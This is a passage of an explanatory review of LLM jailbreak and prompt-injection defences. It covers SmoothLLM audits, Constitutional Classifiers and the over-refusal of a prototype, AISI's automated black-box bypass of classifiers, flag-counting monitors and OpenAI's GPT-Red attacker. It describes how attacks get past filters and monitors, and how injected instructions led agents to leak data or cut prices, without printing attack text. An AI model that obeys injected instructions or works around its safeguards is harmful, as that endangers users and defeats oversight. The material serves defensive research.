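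The audit also concludes that defences can make a model less safe, mainly because the success rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. The auditors suggest that SmoothLLM's random typos disguised requests that the model would otherwise have refused. The evidence for a real increase is weak. It is statistically significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.03), but the audit makes 30 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two should pass by chance. Results also seem to vary somewhat between runs, because the measured rates changed even under the perplexity filter, which detected nothing. Gemma 4's rate, for example, rose from 0% to 5%.

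Self-denoised smoothing cut the rate on Granite 4.1 from 56% to 28%. That fall is twice as large as the increase on Phi-4, which the auditors call the largest effect on single prompts, and is much less likely to be due to chance. The defence did not help Phi-4, whose rate rose to 36%. When the model fills gaps in a fluent jailbreak, the most natural completion often restores the jailbreak.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

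For the conversation monitor, the auditors ran 6,000 conversations in which an attacker spread a harmful goal over four messages. The monitor keeps a running score:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ measures the evidence from message i, and is positive if the message looks more like part of an attack than part of a harmless conversation, and negative if the reverse is true. The monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. For a given rate of false alarms, this rule detects a change almost as fast as any rule can, provided that attack messages raise the score on average.

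The monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a jailbreak (12.1%), and in 523 of the 3,474 that did not (15.1%). The audit counts the 523 alarms as false positives, but many may have been justified, because those conversations appear to be failed attacks.

The monitor's developers reported that it stopped 93% of attacks on their own benchmark. They had not specified how to add up the evidence, so the auditors supplied a rule. The auditors also pooled two ways of scoring messages, one of which only looked for keywords. These choices may partly explain the low detection rate. The audit includes no conversations without the monitor, so it can't show whether the monitor prevented anything.

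The conversations showed that refusing single prompts is a poor guide to a model's safety over several messages. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had refused all 100 single prompts, but 75.7% of the conversations with it ended in a jailbreak. For OLMo 3.1, from the Allen Institute, the figure was 5.0%.

### What the auditors recommend

For single prompts, the auditors found that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence. Each of the four resistant models did better with no defence than Phi-4 or Granite 4.1 did with the best defence. The auditors recommend combining a model that refuses reliably with a monitor that assesses the aim of the whole conversation. They also recommend that any defence that rewrites prompts should remove the harmful goal, because a faithful rewrite can preserve it.

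Before relying on a defence, they say, an operator should write down what it assumes about attacks, test whether it does harm as well as good, and include at least one attack spread over several messages. The operator should also check whether a claimed guarantee is arithmetically possible. In a defence that votes over N altered copies, even a unanimous vote is only a sample of how the model would respond to such copies. With 95% confidence, the share of all possible copies that would agree is at least

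0.025^(1/N)

This exceeds one half only when N is six or more. A vote over five copies can't certify a majority at that confidence level, however well the defence works.

The audit did not measure how often these defences block harmless prompts, except for the monitor, where the figure is disputed. Its attackers also did not know which defence was in place and did not try to get round it, so a determined attacker could succeed more often.

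### Where PAIR belongs

One of the audit's figures groups PAIR with GCG as a token-level attack, which adds an optimised string to a request. But Chao and colleagues, who created PAIR, say it generates "semantic jailbreaks", and Robey and colleagues call it a "semantic attack". *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues, 2025) calls it prompt-level, its term for attacks that work through the meaning of the prompt.

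These labels mix several separate questions. One is who or what writes the text, and another is what the search changes, if there is a search. A third is how much access to the model the attacker needs, and a fourth is whether the result is fluent. The answers don't always go together, as four published attacks show:

| Attack | What writes the text | What the search changes | Access needed | Fluent? |
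|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | A search program | Individual tokens | White-box | No |
| AutoDAN | A search program | Readable prompts | White-box | Yes |
| PAIR | A language model | Whole prompts | Black-box | Yes |
| LASH | A language model | The mix of existing attacks | Black-box | Yes |

AutoDAN, from 2023, needs information from inside a model, as GCG does, but its prompts are readable. PAIR is as automated as GCG, but its prompts read more like human writing. The audit seems to have grouped the three older attacks by how they find a prompt, then described them as if they all produced the same kind of text.

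Newer papers still classify attacks in different ways. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the division into token-level and prompt-level attacks, and puts prompts written by both humans and automated attackers in the second group. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts attacks into seven families by how they work, such as persuasion or encoding, and *JailBound* (2026) has a separate category for attacks that combine several tactics. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) objects that most schemes describe an attack's form or how it was generated, and instead sorts harmful prompts by the kind of cyberattack they would assist. A success rate for "semantic attacks" in one study can therefore cover quite different attacks from those given the same label in another.

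### What happens when attacks combine

Hybrid attacks make the old categories even harder to apply. Under a broad definition, PAIR also counts as a hybrid, because it uses automated search to refine fluent text.

Several published hybrids have outperformed the methods they combine. *LASH* (Nafi, Suya and colleagues, 2026) reported an average success rate of 74.5% for a hybrid of three existing attacks, compared with 40.7% for the best of the three. The test used 100 harmful requests and six models, and allowed each attack up to 160 queries per request. The models were fairly small or old, and the hybrid's rate on the newest, GPT-5.4 nano, was only 31%. GPT-4o mini both scored candidates during the hybrid's search and judged the final responses, which may have inflated the hybrid's results.

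Nafi and colleagues also tested the attacks against three defences. These are the average success rates in per cent for the hybrid and two of its components, PAIR and a related attack called TAP:

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 27.5 | 26.5 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| TAP | 40.7 | 40.7 | 24.8 | 8.2 |
| LASH | 74.5 | 70.8 | 41.5 | 18.0 |

The perplexity filter made almost no difference, much as in the audit. But SmoothLLM substantially reduced the success of all three attacks, although their text is fluent. Robey and colleagues had similarly found that it reduced PAIR's success by 60% across four models. The audit found no such benefit against jailbreaks that people had shared online.

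One possible reason is that an automated attacker keeps whatever wording works on one model, and small changes can stop it working. A prompt that people pass around has usually worked for many of them, perhaps on several models, so it may depend less on its exact wording. Nobody has tested this directly. If this explanation is right, PAIR's prompts share some of the fragility of GCG's strings, even though they are as fluent as human-written jailbreaks. The audit's grouping would then be misleading about perplexity but partly right about small edits.

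### Choosing a filter without knowing the attack

A defender who picks one filter for token-level attacks and another for semantic ones has to know which kind is coming. But a filter receives only the text, which doesn't show whether a person or a program wrote it, what kind of search produced it, or whether the attacker had access to the model's internals. Of the four properties in the classification above, only fluency is visible in the input, and a hybrid prompt can be fluent in one part and gibberish in another.

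Perplexity filters are still worth having for the attacks they can detect, and they take very little extra compute because a model computes the necessary probabilities anyway. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested one at Google DeepMind on emails containing hidden instructions for the model. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, it detected 75% of the emails from an attack that produces unreadable strings, with no false positives on a set of harmless emails. It did poorly against a readable attack, and passing the filter shows only that a prompt reads like normal text.

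Llama Guard, which screened both prompts and responses for harmful content, reduced the hybrid's success far more than the perplexity filter did. It still let 18% of the attacks through, and because all 100 requests were harmful, the test doesn't show how many legitimate requests it would block. Classifiers based on meaning are better suited to stopping fluent attacks, but attackers can search for ways past them too.

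A defence can also avoid depending on the attacker's wording. The strongest defence that Shi and colleagues tested did not use the suspicious email as input. It compared the action the model was about to take with what the user had asked for, so it could stop the model from sending an email when the user had only wanted a summary. It stayed effective when attackers adapted to it, while many of the other defences did well against a fixed set of attacks but failed when those attacks changed slightly. This exact check would not work for jailbreaks, because the user is the attacker and wants the harmful action. A filter on the model's output offers part of the same advantage, since the danger of an answer does not depend on how the attacker phrased the request.

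## Constitutional Classifiers and the UK government's automated test of them

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen both the requests a model receives and the answers it gives. They are mainly meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February 2025 they failed completely once in about 3,700 hours of attacks by members of the public. A year later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that it had got past the classifiers with an automated attack that cost about $330 to run.

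### From written rules to training examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built the first version, starting with a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked kinds include purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The allowed kinds include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines. Sharma and colleagues found they needed the allowed list to limit over-refusal, because it gives the classifier harmless examples that are similar to the harmful ones.

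Anthropic had already used a constitution to train Claude itself, in Constitutional AI. In the newer method, the rules train a separate filter, in these steps:

1. A model without safety training writes requests that cover every category in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
2. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
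3. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing techniques, including attacks that run over several messages.
4. Anthropic adds a large pool of ordinary harmless text and trains the classifiers on the whole collection.

When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples, without paying people to write and label thousands of dangerous texts. The rewritten examples also address mismatched generalisation, because the classifier is trained on harmful content in many languages and formats. Detection improved with more training data, more kinds of rewriting and larger classifiers. However, the examples can only cover disguises that Anthropic has thought of or its models have generated.

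### Stopping an answer partway through

The first version used an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier read the whole request before Claude answered. It learned to block harmful requests and also attempts to agree on a code with Claude, because the output classifier saw only the answer and might not recognise a harmful one written in that code.

Chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, and users would notice the delay if the output classifier waited for the end. So after every token, the classifier estimates the probability pₜ that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the service stops the answer.

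To learn this, the classifier minimises

L = λ × L_text + Σ L_harm(y, pₜ), summed over every token t

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and L_harm measures how far each estimate is from y. L_text is the usual next-token prediction error, weighted by λ. Including it keeps the classifier from losing its general language ability.

The service can't take back a decision to stop an answer, so one high estimate matters more than any number of low ones after it. Sharma and colleagues first trained the classifier using its estimate at each token, which made the training stable. They then gradually replaced this with its highest estimate so far, because that determines whether the service stops an answer.

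### Thousands of hours of human attacks

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding faults. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten prohibited questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the bounty (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400).

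None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model would give, no report answered more than five.

Many of the better reports scored well by exploiting the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that earned points through length alone. A fault in the test service, rather than the classifier, also produced what first looked like a universal jailbreak by letting users see up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

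To find out which part of the system was doing the work, the researchers reran a random tenth of the participants' prompts with different safeguards in place:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Claude's own safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The rate without safeguards is low, probably because participants changed the meaning of many questions to get them through. But Claude's own training stopped few of these prompts, and the classifiers stopped most of the rest.

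Sharma and colleagues also argue that a partial jailbreak is much less useful than it may seem, since making a weapon takes many steps. In their illustrative model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes that success at each step is independent. The assumption fails for a universal jailbreak, because whatever worked on the first question will probably work on the tenth, so Anthropic's tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

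The prototype was too strict for real use because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Its record against the red-teamers is therefore weak evidence of how well a usable filter would resist attack.

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of allowed content, this time only for chemical weapons. In automated tests, these cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Running them increased the computation required by 23.7%. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. With rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the increase was small partly because these classifiers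 covered only chemical weapons.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one.

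The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker without expertise might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. It said that in normal operation it could watch for and investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, then update the classifiers if those users had found a weakness.

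### One classifier for the whole exchange

Further testing showed that keeping the two classifiers separate was a weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter a harmful request through harmless material, and others that get the model to disguise its answer so that it makes sense only alongside the question. Neither classifier had enough context to recognise these attacks reliably.

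These attacks also made the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options. Cunningham and colleagues were still concerned, because the gap between the two attacks suggested that others could reduce accuracy less. Zhu and colleagues later found much smaller losses on newer Claude models, which supports that concern.

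The January 2026 version replaces the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This made the system harder to break but cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to monitor every answer.

Two changes reduced the compute required. The first was to screen all traffic with a lightweight classifier and pass only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more compute. The lightweight classifier can raise many false alarms, because each leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

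The second was to replace the lightweight classifier with a probe, like those Ye and colleagues used to study role confusion, that reads Claude's activations. Claude already computes these when it writes an answer, so the probe adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues give an example using Google's open-weight Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while running even the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

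Training a probe to judge unfinished text raises a difficulty. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. The training labels apply to complete exchanges, so the same paragraph appears once as harmful and once as harmless, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% for text that is plainly innocent. Cunningham and colleagues give each position t in the text a weight

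wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σ exp(zₛ / τ), where the sum runs over all positions s

Here zₜ is the probe's harm score averaged over the last 16 tokens, which keeps a single odd token from setting off an alarm. A lower τ concentrates the weight on the highest scores. Positions with low scores get little weight, so there is almost no penalty for scoring the opening paragraph of a harmful answer as harmless. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer carries a large penalty, which is appropriate because it would end the answer.

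If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Together, the probe and the classifier detected more jailbreaks than either did alone, and more than two ordinary classifiers did together. They tended to make different mistakes, perhaps because the probe reads Claude's internal state and the classifier reads the text.

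Outside red-teamers attacked each stage of the design, trying to get answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the eight in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Computing cost, compared with the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
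| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and well established. The evidence on robustness is weaker because the rates depend on a handful of discoveries. If every query had the same small chance of breaking either the first or the last system, the discoveries would still favour the last system at least this much about 15% of the time. The bounty rules, the questions and the Claude model behind the classifiers also changed between some of the tests.

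In an estimated 1,736 hours, no red-teamer in the bounty programme found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions. None found one for the two-stage system in the third row either, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks of it. This took substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. It describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the original paper. Against the two-classifier system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the external classifiers did, so scientists probably see more refusals than average.

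### The classifiers on current models

Anthropic still trains classifiers from written rules, but its newer models need them for more than weapons. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity could help attackers do serious harm, but that the questions attackers might ask are often useful to legitimate researchers too. It set the classifiers to trigger on many of these questions, and expected some users to find them frustrating.

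On Fable 5, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, so up to one session in twenty may have involved one. That isn't directly comparable with one query in 2,000, since a session can contain many queries, but it suggests that the newer classifiers trigger far more often.

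In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It described the constitution's allowed uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on newly generated data. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the new version triggers on far fewer harmless requests and still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next release, in September, describes one model in two forms. The public form, Claude Fable 5.1, has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection.

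### An attacker who sees only "blocked" or "not blocked"

Anthropic's classifiers give an attacker very little feedback. Many automated searches need a score that rises as the attack improves, or at least a written reply that hints at what went wrong. A classifier of this kind reveals only whether it blocked the input. A strong one blocks nearly every early attempt, so the attacker can't tell which attempts came close.

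AISI announced on 17 February 2026 that it had automated an attack under these conditions. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the method found universal jailbreaks of both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. AISI ran the search on a small number of questions, and the resulting text also worked on other questions about biological misuse.

An automated grader checked each answer for specific technical details. The scores on the new questions were:

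| Target | Average score | Average when taking the best of 50 attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Constitutional Classifiers, with basic prompting for better answers | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 75.6% | 94.3% |

These figures are average scores, not attack success rates, so 68% could come from full answers to about two thirds of the questions or from incomplete answers to all of them. Without the attack, the average score against Constitutional Classifiers was zero. The rise from 25.5% to 68% shows that getting past the classifier and getting a good answer are separate problems, and that AISI could improve the answers fairly easily once it had got past the classifier.

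The attack on Constitutional Classifiers took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330, or a twentieth of a cent per query. The attack on GPT-5's classifier took about 800,000 queries and cost $210. For comparison, participants in Anthropic's 2025 public test produced a little over 300,000 chats in total.

Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had succeeded against its classifiers, and agreed that this one would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no such attack that had beaten GPT-5's input classifier without starting from attacks written by people.

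The low running costs don't include developing the method, which was most of the work and took AISI months. Even with AISI's help, a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce it. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, and the test doesn't show that such attackers could now bypass them.

The attack was also only partly automated. AISI added a basic jailbreak found by a person to stop the main model from refusing, and it notes that such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. For GPT-5, AISI reports a result against the input classifier, which is only one of the safeguards OpenAI can put around a model.

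AISI's announcement does not say which version of Constitutional Classifiers it attacked. It compares the result with the 3,700 hours of human effort in the 2025 public test, but the target may still have been a different version. The result is strong evidence against relying on this type of classifier alone. Because the version is unknown, the result is only weak evidence about how the January 2026 version, with its probe, would have performed.

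AISI told both companies about the attack before publishing, and both developed specific countermeasures. It withheld the code, the attack text and some details of the method. Blocking the text it had found would not be enough, because someone could rerun the search on the updated classifier to look for new text. AISI expects that better classifiers alone may struggle to stop this kind of attack.

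### Looking across many requests

The search for a jailbreak is easier to detect than the finished jailbreak, because the search has to send a great many requests and the classifier flags a large number of them. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), the paper on the attack, concludes that developers need to add batch-level monitoring, which looks for patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one by itself.

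Some invented numbers show why this could work. Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of requests from an ordinary account and 30% from an account running a search. Over 1,000 requests, the ordinary account would average one flag and the searching account 300. A single flag isn't enough to tell the accounts apart, since ordinary users also get flagged, but the totals are very different.

A developer could investigate every account that reaches ten flags within 1,000 requests. If an ordinary user's flags occur independently, only about one ordinary account in nine million would reach that limit, while the search would reach it after about 33 requests. With a limit of three flags, the developer would notice the search after about ten requests, but would also investigate about 8% of ordinary accounts.

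In practice, flags are not independent, because people ask about the same subjects repeatedly. A toxicologist whose work set off the classifier 2% of the time would average 20 flags in 1,000 requests and would reach the limit of ten without doing anything wrong. Using the limit to start a review would make more sense than closing the account automatically.

At the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic measured on real traffic, a company that sent 660,000 harmless requests would expect about 330 flags. A fixed limit on the number of flags would therefore catch large customers along with attackers, so monitoring also needs to account for the share of requests that the classifier flags.

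AISI ran its test on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. It says the repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned, so an ordinary customer might not have been able to send anything close to 660,000 queries. The test therefore measured how well the classifiers held up against an attacker who could keep trying indefinitely.

The conversation monitor that Pratap and colleagues audited missed most attacks, but it had to detect a harmful goal spread over messages that could each seem innocent. A monitor that counts flags has an easier task during a search like AISI's, because the classifier has already marked many of the requests as harmful.

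Counting flags on each account separately could miss an attacker who spreads the work over many accounts, since each would show less evidence. A finished jailbreak may also set off few flags because it is made to get past the classifier, and someone who received it from another person would have no suspicious search on record. The monitor therefore has to detect the search before it succeeds. It is most useful alongside the classifier, which forces the attacker to make many attempts, and AISI recommends it as part of a layered defence.

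### How long experts need

AISI also measures safeguards by how long its own red-teamers take to find a universal jailbreak, and some systems have improved a good deal by that measure. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* attributes the improvement to added layers of protection, including OpenAI's deliberative alignment and Anthropic's classifiers, and to companies putting more effort into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

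The rise from ten minutes to seven hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, comes from tests of two leading systems on biological misuse. The red-teamers broke the first with an attack that was already public but had to develop a new one for the second, so only the seven hours include time spent developing an attack.

AISI did not name the two systems, and the comparison doesn't show that models in general became 40 times harder to break in half a year. In the December 2025 talk, Davies, who leads the red team, gave figures that varied nearly as much among models available at the time:

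| What differed | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the requests, same model | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Developer, recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first row reflects a choice about which subjects to protect. A classifier trained on rules about biological weapons doesn't block requests about fraud, so a model can be very hard to break in one area and easy in another. AISI notes that subjects with fewer harmless uses can have stricter filters, so biology may also be easier to protect without inconveniencing many people.

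AISI needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, which showed that by spring 2026 strong protection was no longer limited to biology. OpenAI later updated the safeguards, but The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

Davies calls the time needed to break safeguards a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. The red team also gets better with practice, so safeguards could improve without taking longer to break. Automation makes the measure even harder to interpret, because the attack on Constitutional Classifiers took months to invent but needs little human time to run again. Neither figure alone describes how hard the classifiers are to break.

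The weak link Davies reported between capability and resistance comes from comparing models' scores on GPQA, the science test, with how often attacks from a public red-teaming competition succeeded against them. The correlation was about 0.31 (R² = 0.097), so more capable models tended to resist slightly better, but the link was far too weak to predict how any one model would do. The competition was about AI agents, and the figure might differ for questions about weapons.

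Greater capability can even help the attacker if the safeguards don't improve with it. AISI gives the example of a model that understands a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it does not. Wei and colleagues warned of the same mismatch in 2023. A probe may have an advantage because it reads the activations of the more capable model, which must interpret a disguised request to answer it. This would fit Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the probe caught attacks the external classifier missed, though they did not test that explanation separately.

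## Automated attackers used to train safer models

Developers also attack their own models automatically and train them to resist the attacks that work. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed GPT-Red, an attacker it built for this purpose and used in training GPT-5.6. In August Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents designed the safety training themselves. The models from both efforts resisted far more of the attacks in their tests, but OpenAI's results are for prompt injection, which is a different problem from jailbreaking.

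### Prompt injection

A prompt injection gets a model to follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. In an indirect prompt injection, the hostile instructions are in content that the model reads during a task, such as an email, a web page or a file. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise their inbox, and one of the emails might contain an instruction to send private documents to a stranger. In a direct prompt injection, a user tries to override the rules of the company that runs the service by writing instructions in their own message.

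OpenAI trains its models to give system instructions the most authority, followed by developer instructions, user instructions, and text from tools.

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect injection. This makes the right behaviour easier to define for injections, where the model should ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task. For jailbreaks, someone has to decide which requests are harmful and how much help is too much.

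### Training the attacker and its targets together

Training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them is called adversarial training. In its standard form, it looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

E[max L(θ, x, a)], with the maximum over all attacks a in a set A

Here x is a task, E is the average over tasks, and L measures how badly the model behaves when someone uses attack a. Nobody can search every possible attack, so a developer trains on the attacks it has. *GPT-Red* explains that collections of attacks from human red-teamers or real incidents are small, and that a model can soon learn their patterns while remaining vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

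OpenAI's solution was to train an attacker that keeps finding new attacks as its targets improve, a method known as self-play. The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Software chooses a task, a defender model, a place where an outsider could insert text, and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises the draft until it is ready to submit.
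3. Automated checks reject any attack that a real outsider could not have carried out, and the attacker gets no reward for it.
4. The defender meets the submitted attack in the middle of its task. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Rewarding the defender for completing the task matters because a defender that did nothing would be safe from every attack. The attacker can usually change only one tool response or a few unimportant files. But it sometimes has an advantage over a real attacker because it sees everything the defender did and the probabilities the defender assigned to each token.

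In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow style of attack. OpenAI therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths. Attacks that worked on one of nine defenders did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

OpenAI ran a smaller experiment to test whether self-play makes better defenders. It trained separate defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could try out its attacks first, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender trained with self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust to direct prompt injections kept out of training. This is good evidence for self-play because the attacker was the main difference between the runs.

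OpenAI trained the full version of GPT-Red with roughly as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. It then used GPT-Red to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training.

### What OpenAI measured before and after

To test GPT-Red, OpenAI recreated a 2025 prompt injection competition whose scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test its attacks on the target. Some of GPT-Red's lead therefore comes from testing attacks on the target and some from its training. OpenAI adds that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

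GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

GPT-5.6 was much harder to attack than earlier models. According to *GPT-Red*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier on the company's hardest direct injection benchmark. The total gain from training with GPT-Red is probably larger, because OpenAI had already used weaker versions of it to train several earlier models. One class of attack exploits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied by imitating the target's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The two models differ in other ways too, so GPT-Red may not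 account for all of that change.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in 2,000. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI also reports that the model's ordinary abilities were unaffected and that the safety gains did not seem to come from refusing legitimate requests.

### Attacks the model had not seen

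Several of OpenAI's tests address the worry that GPT-5.6 had only memorised GPT-Red's attacks. For one of them, OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. The table shows the results for indirect prompt injection:

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Share of attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks | The attacks | More than 50% |
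| One dataset from each area, such as web search | The tasks and scenarios | More than 50% |
| Coding with tools | The whole area of work | More than 50% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the recreated competition | The scenarios | More than 96% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | The attackers | 100% |

GPT-5.6's best result in the first three rows was 89%, so it failed on at least 11% of the attacks in each test. Noise in the scoring may explain some of the failures, and OpenAI chose the attacks in the first row for their strength. Even so, the model's resistance carried over only partly to the hardest new cases.

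Most of these tests used attacks from GPT-Red, whose style GPT-5.6 had trained against. The human attacks are a better check on whether the model learned something more general, but people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed, so they could not adapt them to it. A stronger test would use an equally capable attacker from outside OpenAI, with time to study the new model.

GPT-Red has since found self-replicating prompt injections, which spread much like a computer worm. In simulations, agents copied hostile instructions into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI disclosed the attack on 25 September, saw no effects outside the simulations, and plans to train future models against it. Self-play is meant to find new attacks for the developer to train against, but the developer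 can't train against a new kind of attack until the automated attacker has found it.

### How far the results apply to jailbreaks

In some of its training, GPT-Red practised jailbreaks by trying to steer conversations towards prohibited help. A judge scored how close each answer came to the most harmful one possible. OpenAI excluded attacks that already contained the harmful material and only asked for it in another form, such as a translation, because the attacker would have learned nothing new.

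GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injection. The attacks that OpenAI describes adding to GPT-5.6's training were prompt injections, as were those in the before-and-after tests. OpenAI says it also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks. Even so, AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The model's high scores on prompt injection are therefore a poor measure of how well it resists jailbreaks.

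Some of the training may still help against jailbreaks. A model that has learned to ignore text in a web page that imitates its own reasoning may also ignore such text in a user's message, where Ye and colleagues used it as a jailbreak. OpenAI does not report testing this.

GPT-5.6 learned to resist nearly all attacks of this kind with no reported loss of ability, which suggests that such training harms a model's reasoning less than Ye and colleagues feared. Good scores on ordinary tasks don't show, however, whether the model's chain of thought still reliably predicts what it does next.

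### AI agents that design the training

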